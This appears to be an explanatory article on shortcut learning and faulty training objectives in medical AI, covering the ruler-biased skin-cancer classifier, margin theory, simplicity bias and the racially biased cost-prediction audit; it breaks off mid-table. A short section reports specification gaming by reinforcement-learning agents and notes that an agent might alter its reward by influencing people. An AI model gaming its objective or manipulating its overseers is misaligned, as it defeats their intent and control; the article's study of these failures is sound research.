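# Faulty training objectives in high-stakes AI: medical models that rely on irrelevant features

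## How a medical model is trained, and where its objective can go wrong

A medical image classifier is a program that takes a picture, such as a photograph of a mole, and returns the probability that the patient has a disease. To train one, developers collect thousands of pictures with known diagnoses, and an algorithm adjusts the program until its outputs match those diagnoses as closely as possible. The measure of how closely they match is the training objective. It is a proxy for what the developers want, a program that recognises disease in new patients, and a model can do well on it for reasons unrelated to disease.

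The dermatologist Roberto Novoa and computer scientists at Stanford University trained a skin-cancer classifier on 129,000 images of benign and malignant lesions. They compared it with board-certified dermatologists on other images with known biopsy results and published the findings in *Nature* in February 2017. Novoa told The Daily Beast that the algorithm did as well as the dermatologists but was more likely to call a lesion malignant if a ruler lay beside it. Dermatologists tend to hold a ruler against a lesion only when it worries them, so rulers appeared more often in pictures of cancers. Novoa gave no figure for the size of the effect, so the case is better evidence that a classifier can pick up such a cue than of how many patients the cue would harm. Other researchers later measured the same problem in a controlled study of the ink that surgeons use to mark suspicious moles.

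Training did not penalize the classifier for using the ruler. The training algorithm compares each answer with the recorded diagnosis and adjusts the classifier to bring the two closer together. In those images, a ruler helped to predict the diagnosis, and the objective does not distinguish skin pixels from ruler pixels.

### From images to a score

Each training example pairs an image with a target, the recorded quantity that the model learns to predict. For a skin-cancer classifier the target is the recorded diagnosis, ideally one that a biopsy has confirmed, written as *y* = 1 for malignant and *y* = 0 for benign. The model is typically a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic operations with millions of adjustable numbers called weights. It turns the pixels of an image into a probability *p*. A loss function then scores how far *p* lies from *y*. A common choice is cross-entropy:

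loss = −[*y* log *p* + (1 − *y*) log(1 − *p*)]

For a malignant lesion, an answer of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11 and an answer of 0.1 gives a loss of 2.30, so confident mistakes increase the loss sharply. The algorithm calculates whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the average loss over a batch of images. It then adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss and repeats the process many thousands of times.

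Suppose, as an invented example, that 200 of 1,000 training images show cancers, and that a ruler appears in 120 of the cancer images and 160 of the 800 benign ones. A model that outputs a cancer probability of 0.20 for every image has an average loss of 0.50. A model that detects only the ruler, and outputs 0.43 when there is one and 0.11 when there is none, lowers the loss to 0.44 without using any information about the skin.

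After training, developers test the model on images they kept out of training, called the test set, to check that it has not just memorised its examples. They often draw the test set at random from the same collection as the training images, so a shortcut that works on the training images can also work on the test set.

### Sensitivity, specificity and AUC

A classifier returns a probability, but a clinic needs a decision, so someone has to choose a threshold above which a lesion is biopsied. Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases the model flags at that threshold. Specificity is the share of healthy cases it clears. The same measures apply to practitioners. Stanford University (2024) reported on a review of 12 studies, with more than 67,000 evaluations of possible skin cancers, in which practitioners without AI assistance had a sensitivity of about 75% and a specificity of about 81.5%.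 For 100 people with skin cancer and 1,000 with harmless lesions, those rates give the following counts.

| | Flagged | Cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 75 | 25 | 100 |
| No cancer | 185 | 815 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is 75 out of 100 and specificity is 815 out of 1,000. Of the 260 people flagged, 185 have no cancer, so about seven in ten alarms are false even though both percentages look respectable. A lower threshold would catch some of the 25 missed cancers but send more healthy people to biopsy. EBSCO's *Artificial Intelligence for Skin Cancer Identification* describes this trade-off in a study of a diagnostic app whose sensitivity the researchers had set fairly high. Using the app would have meant 72 additional biopsies to find 8 additional melanomas. EBSCO judged the app more cautious than its comparators, which does not mean it was more accurate.

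The AUC, or area under the curve, does not depend on a choice of threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen diseased case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one, with ties counted as half. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The invented ruler detector from above has an AUC of 0.70. In 48% of pairs, the cancer has a ruler and the benign lesion does not, and half of the 44% of pairs that tie adds another 22%. A reader who saw only the AUC might think the model was judging the skin itself, with mediocre results.

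### Where the fault can lie

The training target may measure the wrong thing, because developers often use a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the one that matters. In the 2010s, for example, American health systems chose patients for extra care with software that predicted each patient's future medical costs as a proxy for illness. The software gave low scores to sick people on whom little money had been spent. Such an objective is misspecified, meaning that it gives a high score to behaviour its designers do not want. More records of the same sort do not help, because a model that predicted costs perfectly would still rank patients by cost.

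In other cases the target is sound, but the training data contain a shortcut, a feature that predicts the target in those data but has no stable link to the condition of interest. A core feature, such as the structure of a lesion, keeps its link to the condition across hospitals and patients. Shortcut learning is training that yields a model whose predictions depend on a shortcut. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) cites neural networks for diagnosing COVID-19 that had learned the position in which patients were scanned. Staff choose that position, and a patient too ill to stand will probably be scanned lying down.

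Shortcuts in medical images come from many sources. *Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Segmentation* (2024) lists signs of treatment, notes about the diagnosis and signs of related diseases. It also describes how scanners and protocols give each hospital's images a distinctive style. If one hospital supplies most of the cancers in a collection and another supplies most of the healthy cases, a model can separate the two groups by recognising the scanner. Networks can also learn to read race or gender from a chest X-ray, which can serve as a shortcut when a disease is more common in one group. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) adds differences in image resolution, and warns that models that rely on shortcuts fail under distribution shift, when the data they are used on differs from the data they learned from.

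Developers miss many of these failures before release because the test set often contains the same shortcut as the training data. Physics World describes an experiment with bone radiographs, which carry small printed labels. A network trained only on the labels diagnosed abnormalities with an AUC of 0.638, well above chance, so the labels were informative in the test images too. Networks trained on the whole images reached 0.844. A radiologist inspected 500 heatmaps, which mark the image regions that most influence a network's output, and found that 89% emphasized the labels. Covering the labels and retraining raised the AUC by 0.013, to 0.857. Someone who saw only the 0.844 would have had no reason to suspect a problem.

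The obvious remedy is to test on images from somewhere else, which researchers call external validation, but this remains uncommon. In *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis*, Phuntsho, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) reviewed 705 studies that adapted foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data for reuse in many tasks. They could confirm independent external validation in 173 of them, or 24.5%. An external test is also not always enough, as the COVID-19 work cited in *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* found, because staff at a second hospital may have the same habits as staff at the first. Dermatologists in many clinics use a ruler when a mole worries them, so a model that detects rulers could do quite well on images from another archive and still fail on photographs that patients take at home.

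The Stanford classifier was trained to predict the recorded diagnosis of each lesion, which was a reasonable target, but rulers in the training images provided a shortcut. Novoa's account does not make clear whether rulers also appeared in the images used to compare the classifier with dermatologists, and so whether they contributed to its good result.

### Reward hacking, specification gaming and goal misgeneralisation

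AI safety researchers have their own terms for related failures. Most of these terms come from work on a different kind of system, one trained by reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent takes actions in an environment, a reward function scores the results, and training adjusts the agent to raise the reward. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), a post from the AI laboratory DeepMind, defined specification gaming as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". It is also called reward hacking.

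Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated robot arm that was supposed to stack a red block on a blue one. The designers rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face, so the agent flipped the block over instead of stacking it. They also describe a boat-racing agent that earned extra reward for hitting green blocks along the course. It went round in circles hitting the same blocks instead of finishing the race. Designers add such intermediate rewards, known as reward shaping, to make learning easier, but shaping can change which behaviour is best unless it is "potential-based". Roughly, the bonus for each step must equal the gain in some fixed measure of progress, so that a loop back to the starting point earns no bonus overall.

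Goal misgeneralisation is a separate failure, in which the objective is correct but the model learns a rule that satisfies it in training and not in new conditions. For example, an agent rewarded for reaching an exit might learn to go to green doors if the exit was always beside one in training. It would then go to a green door even when the exit was elsewhere.

These terms carry over only partly from agents to classifiers, because the two are trained differently. A classifier's training images are fixed in advance, each comes with the recorded right answer, and the classifier's answer to one image has no effect on the next. An agent's actions change what happens next, so training can lead it into situations that its designers never considered. Its reward scores what it did without supplying the action it should have taken. Krakovna and colleagues warn that an agent in the real world might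 even alter the reward itself, for instance by influencing the people whose preferences it is meant to satisfy, whereas a classifier in training cannot edit the recorded diagnoses.

The cost-predicting software is closer to specification gaming, because its stated objective never matched the intended one. The ruler classifier looks more like goal misgeneralisation, although a classifier has no goal in any strong sense and researchers dispute whether its objective was partly at fault.

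Changes to Krakovna's own list of specification gaming examples, a public spreadsheet she has kept since 2018, reflect some of this uncertainty. Hackaday's *The Naughty AIs That Gamed the System* (2018) and the blog post *How AI Agents Cheat* both repeat an entry about a skin-lesion classifier and rulers. A later copy of the spreadsheet, *Specification Gaming Examples*, has entries as recent as 2021 but no skin-lesion case. A rule against classifiers would not explain the absence, since the later copy still includes neural networks that were supposed to tell edible mushrooms from poisonous ones but instead exploited the alternating order of the pictures. The list is therefore weak support for calling the ruler case specification gaming, though writers have often used it that way.

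### Encoding and reliance

A model can encode a shortcut feature without relying on it. It encodes a feature if someone can read the feature from its internal values, for example by training a small second model to predict a patient's age from them. It relies on the feature if changing the feature changes the prediction. Reliance on a ruler in a photograph is easy to test by editing the ruler out and checking whether the score changes. Reliance on age is harder to test because nobody can edit age out of a chest X-ray as cleanly.

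*Detecting Shortcut Learning for Fair Medical AI using Shortcut Testing* (2022) proposes a way around that difficulty. The researchers add an output to the model that predicts a demographic attribute, such as age, and vary how strongly that output influences training. This produces a set of similar models that encode age to different degrees. If the performance gap between age groups changes systematically with the strength of the encoding, the model's unfairness depends on age information. If the gap stays much the same, the encoding is probably incidental. The researchers must first confirm that the extra output changed the encoding, because otherwise an unchanged gap would not be evidence that the encoding is incidental.

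Medical models often seem to encode information that their predictions do not rely on. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations for Attribution* (2025) summarises work in which clinical models often encoded age or sex, but this did not always lead to unfair predictions. It also summarises a study of synthetic brain images in which networks did not use every signal they encoded for their main task. So showing that a network can tell two hospitals apart does not establish that its diagnoses depend on the hospital. Reliance is also not always a fault. Age affects the risk of many diseases, and a model that uses it may be doing what a good doctor does. The 2022 paper treats reliance on an attribute as a probable shortcut when the attribute has no known link to disease risk.

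### What makes a setting high-stakes

A setting is high-stakes when errors do serious harm and are hard to reverse and hard to notice. CSET's *Key Concepts in AI Safety: Specification in Machine Learning*, a brief from a policy research centre at Georgetown University, argues that guarding against faulty specifications matters more as developers deploy systems in such settings. A film recommender that relies on a shortcut may suggest a film the viewer dislikes, but a classifier that mistakes a melanoma for a harmless mole can delay treatment while the cancer spreads. Later treatment may not undo the harm.

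The difficulty of noticing errors gets less attention than their consequences, but it is more relevant to shortcuts. A flagged lesion goes to biopsy, so a false alarm is discovered within days or weeks. A cleared lesion gets no biopsy, so a missed cancer may be discovered years later at a different clinic, or the people who maintain the model may never hear of it. If only 5 of the 25 missed cancers in the table above ever reached the clinic's records, sensitivity calculated from those records would be 75 out of 80, or 94%, when the real figure is 75%. In criminal justice, the outcome can be missing altogether, because when a judge detains a defendant over a high risk score, nobody learns whether that person would have offended if released.

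Clinicians provide some protection because, according to Stanford University, they assess the patient themselves and decide whether to accept an algorithm's suggestion. The ruler weakens that protection because it appears in the picture when a dermatologist is already worried. The classifier's high score then partly reflects the dermatologist's own suspicion, and the dermatologist may mistake it for a second opinion.

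## Why minimising a loss can favour an irrelevant feature

A model that relies on a ruler in the image can be the best solution to the problem its developers set. If the ruler predicts the recorded diagnosis better than the lesion does, training that works properly will produce a model that relies on the ruler. Sometimes training also produces such a model when the lesion alone would be enough for a perfect score. These two situations have different causes and need different remedies.

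### When the ruler predicts better than the lesion

In a hypothetical set of photographs, half show cancers and half show harmless moles. The lesion looks malignant in 80% of the cancers and 20% of the moles. A ruler lies beside 90% of the cancers and 10% of the moles. The two cues are independent given the diagnosis, so a cancer that looks malignant is as likely to have a ruler beside it as one that looks benign.

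With enough photographs, the model with the lowest cross-entropy is the one that outputs the true probability of cancer for each combination of cues. Bayes' rule gives those probabilities. The odds of cancer start out even. A malignant appearance multiplies them by 0.8/0.2 = 4, and a benign appearance divides them by 4. A ruler multiplies them by 0.9/0.1 = 9, and its absence divides them by 9. On a logarithmic scale these multiplications become additions:

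log-odds of cancer = ±ln 4 ± ln 9 = ±1.39 ± 2.20

| Lesion looks | Ruler | Log-odds | Probability of cancer | Flagged at equal costs | Flagged if a missed cancer costs five times more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malignant | Yes | +3.58 | 0.97 | Yes | Yes |
| Benign | Yes | +0.81 | 0.69 | Yes | Yes |
| Malignant | No | −0.81 | 0.31 | No | Yes |
| Benign | No | −3.58 | 0.03 | No | No |

When both kinds of error count equally, the classifier follows the ruler whenever the two cues disagree, because the ruler has the larger weight. The classifier is right 90% of the time on photographs like those in training, with an average loss of 0.25. A rule that used only the lesion would be right 80% of the time, with an average loss of 0.50. Training lowers the loss, so it moves the classifier away from the lesion-only rule even if the classifier starts there.

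Now suppose a clinic uses the classifier, and staff there put rulers beside half of all moles at random. The classifier still relies on the ruler, so it is right 50% of the time, while the lesion-only rule is still right 80% of the time. The classifier's average loss rises to 0.88, which is worse than the 0.69 it would get by predicting a probability of 0.5 for every photograph. If patients instead photograph their moles at home without rulers, the classifier labels every mole harmless. In a group with equal numbers of cancers and harmless moles, its accuracy is again 50%, but all the errors are missed cancers.

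A larger collection of the same kind would not help. It would only pin down the four probabilities more exactly.

Developers might hope to fix this by weighting a missed cancer five times as heavily as a false alarm. Flagging a lesion is then worthwhile when 5*p* exceeds 1 − *p*, or when *p* is above 1/6, which lowers the log-odds threshold from 0 to −1.61. On photographs like those in training, sensitivity rises from 90% to 98% and specificity falls from 90% to 72%. Developers could instead multiply the loss on every cancer by five, which adds ln 5 = 1.61 to every log-odds and has the same effect on decisions.

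Either way the weights stay at 1.39 and 2.20, so the classifier still ranks a benign-looking mole with a ruler above a malignant-looking mole without one. In the clinic with random rulers, the AUC is 0.65 whatever the penalty, compared with 0.80 for the lesion alone. The new threshold does work on the home photographs, where the classifier now flags every malignant-looking lesion and no others. But this is luck, because a penalty below 2.25 would leave it clearing everyone, and a penalty above 36 would make it flag everyone.

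### When the lesion is a perfect predictor

In that example the ruler carried information that the lesion did not. But a model can also come to rely on the ruler when the lesion's appearance determines every diagnosis and is therefore enough to bring the loss to zero. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, showed that this kind of reliance can occur even in a very simple model.

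They generated artificial data by a fixed recipe. Each sample has a label *y*, which is +1 or −1 with equal chance. A shortcut *z* equals *y* with probability *ρ* and −*y* otherwise. The model receives a list of *d* numbers:

**x** = [*B* × *z*, *y*, **δ**]

The first number is the shortcut, multiplied by a constant *B* that makes it large. The second is the core feature, which is simply the label. The other *d* − 2 numbers, **δ**, are random noise. The model is linear, so it multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results to give a score *f*. Its loss is the cross-entropy from before, rewritten for labels of +1 and −1:

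loss = log[1 + exp(−*y f*)]

The product *y f* is the margin. It is positive when the answer is correct and grows as the score moves further to the correct side.

In the main simulation, *d* was 300 and *B* was 10. The researchers trained the model on 1,000 samples in which the shortcut agreed with the label 90% of the time, then tested it on 1,000 in which the shortcut agreed only 10% of the time. A model that used only the second number would have scored 100% on both sets. The trained model reached 100% in training but stayed below 40% in testing, even after 50,000 passes through the data. Its final training loss was around one billionth, so training had not got stuck.

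Most of the model's errors were on test samples where the shortcut pointed to the wrong label. It was right on about 30% of these, compared with about 90% of samples where the shortcut agreed with the label. It had used the shortcut for most of the training samples and memorised the noise in the roughly 100 exceptions, which did not help on new samples.

A reversed shortcut is a harsh test. With the same two rates, accuracy would be about 60% if the shortcut had only become uninformative, and about 84% on a test set drawn from the same source as the training data. A developer who did not know that 100% was possible might well be satisfied with 84%.

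### Why training passes over the perfect feature

Many sets of weights classify all the training samples correctly, so the choice among them depends on how training proceeds. The log-loss keeps falling as margins grow but never reaches zero, so training goes on enlarging the weights. Earlier mathematical work had established that when a linear model can separate the two classes, the weights settle into the proportions of the max-margin classifier. This classifier gives every training sample a margin of at least 1 with the smallest possible sum of squared weights.

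Under this rule, a feature with large values adds little to the sum of squares, because it needs only a small weight. Using the core feature alone, a margin of 1 requires a weight of 1, so the sum of squares is 1. With *B* = 10, a weight of 0.1 on the shortcut gives the same margin on every sample where the shortcut agrees with the label, and the sum of squares is 0.01. The samples where it disagrees then have a margin of −1, which the model must raise by 2 using noise.

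With many noise values, the model can also fit the exceptions using small weights. Suppose there are 10 exceptions and 4,000 noise values. The model can multiply each exception's noise pattern by its label, add up the results, and use a small multiple of the sum as its weights for the noise. Each exception matches its own pattern in all 4,000 places, while other samples match it only by chance. Ignoring these chance matches, the squared weights for the noise add up to about 0.01, and those for the whole solution to roughly 0.02. The total would be about 0.25 even for a model that relied equally on the core feature and the shortcut.

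Puli and colleagues turn this into a theorem. Let *n* be the number of training samples and *k* the number of exceptions. For large enough *n*, the max-margin classifier relies more on the shortcut than on the core feature, with probability at least 1 − 1/(3*n*), if

- *k* is less than *n*/10,
- *d* is at least *C*₁ *k* log(3*n*), and
- *B* is greater than *C*₂ √(*d*/*k*),

where *C*₁ and *C*₂ are constants. In words, exceptions must be rare, there must be plenty of noise to memorise them with, and the shortcut must be large. When the theorem applies, accuracy on new exceptions is no better than chance.

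The theorem's guarantee applies only at sizes far larger than the simulation's. In the proof, *C*₁ is about 5.6 million, so with 1,000 samples and a single exception the guarantee would need about 45 million dimensions. The theorem proves that the effect exists, and the simulation is separate evidence that it occurs at ordinary sizes, though not always. In another run, with 200 dimensions and 1,000 samples, the model gave the shortcut some weight and still scored 100% in testing.

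Penalising large weights, the usual defence against memorisation, helped little. In a version with 800 dimensions, the best penalty brought test accuracy to about 50%, and stronger penalties lowered it because they further favoured the shortcut, which needs only small weights. A small neural network with one hidden layer also stayed below 50%.

### Losses that even out the margins

If large margins are the problem, a different loss function might solve it. In the simulation, the shortcut raises the margin of most samples and lowers that of the exceptions. A model that must give every sample the same margin therefore cannot use the shortcut unless the noise exactly cancels the difference. Puli and colleagues prove that the noise cannot do this when there are more samples than dimensions, so the only linear classifier with equal margins on all the training samples puts all its weight on the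 core feature.

They tested four loss functions that push margins towards equality, an approach they call margin control. One follows the log-loss up to a chosen margin and then rises as its mirror image, so it penalises excess confidence as much as a shortfall. Another shrinks the margin before it enters the log-loss, and shrinks large margins most. The other two add a penalty that grows with the size of the score. One of these penalties was already in use as spectral decoupling, with a different justification. All four brought test accuracy on the artificial data to 100% or very near it.

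The researchers then fine-tuned standard image and text networks on three public datasets. Waterbirds has pictures of land birds and water birds, usually on a matching background, which serves as the shortcut. CelebA has celebrity portraits sorted by whether the hair is blond, with gender as the shortcut. CivilComments has online comments sorted by whether they are toxic, with the mention of a demographic group as the shortcut. The researchers measured worst-group accuracy, which is the lowest accuracy in any group after the test set is divided by label and shortcut, for example into water birds on land and water birds on water.

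| Dataset | Log-loss, tuned with shortcut labels | Margin control, tuned with shortcut labels | Log-loss, tuned without them | Margin control, tuned without them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 70.8% | 75.9–80.5% | 69.1% | 74.5–78.7% |
| CelebA | 72.8% | 79.4–82.8% | 57.5% | 70.3–76.7% |
| CivilComments | 60.1% | 67.8–69.9% | 60.7% | 65.6–67.8% |

The ranges cover the four altered losses. "Shortcut labels" means that someone had marked the shortcut in the validation images, which developers use to choose settings such as the learning rate. Hospitals seldom have such labels, so the last two columns are closer to medical practice. Those columns also show the biggest gains on CelebA.

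The improvement is consistent across datasets, but each figure averages only two runs, and even the best result has an error rate of about one in six in the worst group. Part of the gain may also be possible without a new loss. On CelebA, adjusting only the learning rate and the weight penalty changed the worst-group accuracy of ordinary training by more than 20 percentage points.

Penalising some errors more heavily is even less useful here than in the ruler example, because reweighting the samples does not change the max-margin solution when a linear model can separate the classes. Discarding samples to balance the groups in the training data can change the solution, but the smaller dataset is easier to memorise.

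### Predictivity and availability

The multiplier *B* in the artificial data stands for a feature's availability, which is how easily a model can extract the feature from the input. Real features also differ in availability. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish availability from predictivity, which is how reliably a feature indicates the label. They used artificial data to vary the two independently, making a feature more available by amplifying it and, in further experiments, less available by passing it through layers of random transformations.

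They also subtracted a statistically optimal classifier's reliance on the shortcut from the trained model's, because even an optimal classifier may use a shortcut to some extent, as the ruler example shows. The resulting shortcut bias runs from −1 to 1 and is 0 when the model uses the shortcut exactly as much as its predictivity warrants.

The core feature predicted the correct label 90% of the time. Networks relied on whichever feature was more available when the shortcut was as predictive as the core feature. They still relied on the shortcut when it was less predictive, provided it was available enough, and one trained network had a shortcut bias of 0.53. Deeper networks had more of this bias than shallow ones.

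The researchers derived a formula for a simplified network with one very wide hidden layer of ReLU units, a common type. The network is more sensitive to the feature with the larger product *a* × *μ*, where *a* is the amplification and *μ* is a score that rises with predictivity. A feature that is right 90% of the time has a *μ* of 1.28, and one that is right 85% of the time has a *μ* of 1.04. By this formula, the less predictive feature overtakes the other once its amplification is about 1.24 times as great. The derivation needs several approximations, so the result suggests that a modest advantage in amplification can be enough, but it is not a reliable forecast for any real network.

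Linear models showed almost no availability bias in these experiments, but the linear model in the simulation by Puli and colleagues relied on the shortcut. The results differ because of the data. Hermann and colleagues used classes that overlap and inputs with no extra noise to memorise, so a linear model has one best set of weights and can undo the amplification of a feature by shrinking that feature's weight. In the other simulation, the classes separate perfectly and many sets of weights fit, so the size of the features determines which set the model learns.

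In images, a feature can be more available simply because it covers a larger area. Hermann and colleagues drew a circle and a square whose colours each predicted the label, and a standard image network relied more on the larger shape even when the smaller one was more predictive. The network also classified photographs of birds on misleading backgrounds more accurately when the researchers enlarged the bird or removed patches or colour from the background.

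*Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (Scimeca, Oh and colleagues, 2021) describes an earlier experiment in which networks also favoured colour. The researchers trained three quite different kinds of network on simple shapes for which colour, shape, size and orientation all predicted the label perfectly, then tested the networks on shapes for which these cues disagreed. All three kinds relied mainly on colour, and two used almost nothing else. When the researchers left colour out, the networks relied on size instead. Removing a ruler from every photograph may therefore not make a model rely on the lesion, since the model may use another easy cue.

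### Description length, and when more data helps

Scimeca and colleagues argued that the networks relied on colour because it is a simple feature. Far more of the possible settings of a network's weights correspond to simple rules than to complicated ones, so training is more likely to arrive at a simple rule. Researchers call this tendency simplicity bias. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) formulates it in a way that allows numerical predictions.

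They treat learning as a problem of compression. Suppose that someone wants to send a colleague the diagnoses for *N* images that the colleague already has. One way is to send a prediction rule, followed by whatever corrections the rule needs. The total length of the message in bits is

length = (bits to describe the rule) + *N* × (average loss per image, in bits)

The theory is that a trained network resembles the rule that gives the shortest total message, which consists of the rule's description and corrections for its errors. With few images, the description makes up most of the message, so a crude rule gives the shortest total. As the number of images *N* grows, the corrections make up most of the message, and a more accurate rule shortens them by more than it lengthens the description.

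Suppose a ruler rule takes 100 bits to describe and is right 90% of the time, so that corrections take 0.47 bits per image. A lesion rule takes 5,000 bits to describe and is right 95% of the time, so it needs only 0.29 bits per image. In this case collecting more data removes the shortcut, because the lesion rule's extra 4,900 bits of description are outweighed by the 0.18 fewer bits it needs per image once there are more than about 27,000 images, which makes its total message shorter.

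In the earlier example, where the lesion's appearance predicted the diagnosis correctly only 80% of the time, more data never gives the lesion rule a lower loss than the ruler rule. At most, extra photographs lead a model that relied on the ruler alone to use the lesion as well, and it still follows the ruler when the two disagree.

More data can also introduce a shortcut. Suppose that the lesion gives a decent but imperfect prediction, and that a faint pattern in each image reveals which hospital took it. If staff at one hospital measure only suspicious moles and staff at another measure every mole, a ruler might help predict cancer at the first hospital but not at the second. A rule that identifies the hospital and then interprets the ruler could be more accurate than the lesion rule, but it would take many bits to describe, so only a large collection of images would justify it. A developer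 who pools images from many hospitals, as mammography researchers do, could reach that size without noticing the shortcut, because accuracy on similar images would go up.

Marty and colleagues tested both predictions by training networks to tell digits below 5 from the rest in small coloured images of handwritten digits. In one test, colour matched the label 75% of the time and the digit's shape always matched it. Networks relied on colour when trained on few images and on shape when trained on many. In the other test, shape matched the label only 85% of the time, and each image also carried one of 100 small watermarks that revealed which of two colour codes applied. With moderate amounts of data, the networks relied on shape. With more data, they learned the watermarks and used them to read the colours.

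Across many variations, the predicted dataset size at the switch correlated with the observed size at 0.976. The researchers measured a feature's description length by how much data a network needs to learn that feature alone, so the theory uses one fact about learning to predict another. It is still a real prediction, because the separate measurements do not show where a network will switch when both features are present.

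### How far this carries over to clinical networks

These experiments used random numbers, shapes, digits, birds, faces and online comments. The reasoning in the ruler example generalises most easily because it does not depend on the type of model. Any model that fits its training data well will use a shortcut that adds information beyond what the model can get from the lesion.

The result about perfect core features is harder to apply to medicine, because few medical images settle the diagnosis on their own. In the review that Stanford University reported, practitioners missed about a quarter of skin cancers, although this may reflect their own limits more than a lack of visible signs. A badly displaced fracture on an X-ray comes closer to a perfect core feature. However, large networks can fit every training image, including ambiguous and mislabelled ones, and training then continues to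 enlarge margins in much the same way. The mechanism could therefore add to a clinical network's reliance on a ruler that was already informative. For such large networks, the proof about equal margins no longer singles out the core feature, because many solutions have equal margins. The evidence for margin control is then its results for birds, faces and comments.

Availability probably matters in clinics, since the networks used there are deep and nonlinear, and the bias towards available features grew with depth and nonlinearity. A ruler's straight, high-contrast lines look easier to extract than the irregular border of a mole, and a scanner's style affects every pixel of an image. These examples are guesses about availability rather than measurements.

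The description-length theory is the least ready for clinical use. Marty and colleagues used tiny networks and images because estimating a description length means training a network from scratch many times. They also considered rules that use separate features, whereas a real network can blend them, and the networks in their experiments shifted gradually where the theory predicts a sudden switch. Medical developers often start from a network already trained on other images. By this theory, such pretraining makes complicated features easier to learn, but those could include a hospital's signature as well as a lesion's structure.

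### Is the objective at fault?

Researchers disagree about what causes shortcut learning. Some say the training objective is misspecified, while others say it is correct but the model has generalised it wrongly. A third group blames the loss function and the optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts the weights. The ruler example and the simulation with a perfect core feature support different explanations.

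In the ruler example, there is a strong case that the objective is misspecified. The rule that follows the ruler has half the loss of the lesion-only rule, so the objective favours behaviour that the developers do not want. A better optimiser would only reach the unwanted rule sooner. The loss formula itself can be defended, however, because it penalises the classifier every time a ruler leads it to the wrong diagnosis, but the collection contains few such photographs. If developers gathered photographs in which rulers were equally common beside cancers and harmless moles, training with the same formula would give the ruler a weight of ln 1 = 0 and leave the lesion's weight at 1.39. The disagreement is therefore partly about what "objective" means. The formula is sound, but training minimises its average over a particular collection, and here that average is lower for the rule that follows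 the ruler.

Goal misgeneralisation occurs when a system is trained on a correct objective but generalises it wrongly, as with the agent that learned to go to green doors. Rohin Shah and colleagues at DeepMind analysed such failures in 2022. The ruler example counts as goal misgeneralisation only if a correct specification means correct labels. If it means that the desired behaviour gets the best score, the specification in the ruler example was not correct.

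The simulation fits the account better. In it, the core feature alone gives the best possible predictions, and the trained model still uses the shortcut on new data. But saying that the model generalised wrongly describes the outcome without explaining why training produced this rule rather than another that fitted equally well.

Puli and colleagues tested their explanation in a simulation by keeping the data the same and changing the loss function. Test accuracy rose from below 40% to 100%, which is good evidence that log-loss and gradient-based training were responsible for the low accuracy in that simulation. Their experiments with real images don't fully support the paper's title, which is that dataset shift isn't to blame, because the altered losses reduced errors in the worst groups but left many of them in place. A new loss can't be expected to fix the ruler example either, because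 a classifier that stopped using the ruler would be less accurate on the training photographs, and nothing in those photographs shows that it should stop.

Developers with a real classifier do not know which situation they are in. They can retrain it on the same images with an altered loss and see whether it relies less on the shortcut. A large fall in reliance would suggest that the lesion contains enough information. If its reliance changed little, the shortcut may contain information that the lesion does not, and the developers would need different images.

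## Audits of records where the target itself measured the wrong thing

When a model is trained to predict the wrong quantity, as the software that predicted medical costs was, neither a new loss function nor more varied training data can help. Such a model can do harm even if it predicts its target accurately in every hospital and for every group of patients. Most of the evidence for this fault comes from existing records, which let researchers check whether people with equal scores are equally ill.

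### Medical costs as a measure of illness

Health systems used the cost-predicting software to help allocate places in care-management programmes, which are expensive because they give patients with complex needs dedicated nurses and extra primary-care appointments. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied the scores that one widely used product gave to 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients of a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. They also had the patients' insurance claims, diagnoses and laboratory results, and they knew what the software was trained to predict, which outsiders seldom know.

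The software used a patient's insurance claims from one year to predict their total medical costs in the next. Race was not an input. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if their score was above the 97th percentile, and it asked primary-care doctors to consider those above the 55th.

To look for bias, the researchers tested whether a score meant the same thing for both groups:

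average of *Y* among Black patients with score *R* = average of *Y* among white patients with score *R*

Black and white patients with the same score had nearly equal costs the next year, but the Black patients were sicker. At the median score, costs were $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, 26% more than the 3.8 among white patients. Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients with the same score.

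The two results are consistent because the hospital's Black patients had lower costs for the same amount of illness. With the number of chronic conditions held constant, the difference was $1,801 a year. All the patients had insurance, so Obermeyer and colleagues point to other obstacles, such as transport, work and childcare. They also point to distrust of the health system and to how doctors treat Black patients. Black patients also had lower spending on surgery and specialists but higher spending on emergency visits and dialysis.

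### What changed with a different target

The study's best-known result is that removing the bias would have raised the share of Black patients among those automatically identified from 17.7% to 46.5%. This figure comes from a simulation, not from a retrained model. The researchers took the white patient just above the threshold and the Black patient just below it, and swapped them if the Black patient had more chronic conditions. They repeated this until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The simulation used illnesses recorded during the year that the score was meant to predict, which nobody could have known when the software calculated the score. So 46.5% is better read as a measure of the size of the gap than as a forecast of what better software would do.

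A separate experiment is closer to what a developer could do. The researchers trained three models on two-thirds of their data, again without race, changing only the target. In the remaining third, they then looked at the 3% of patients each model scored highest.

| Target | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the top 3% |
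|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

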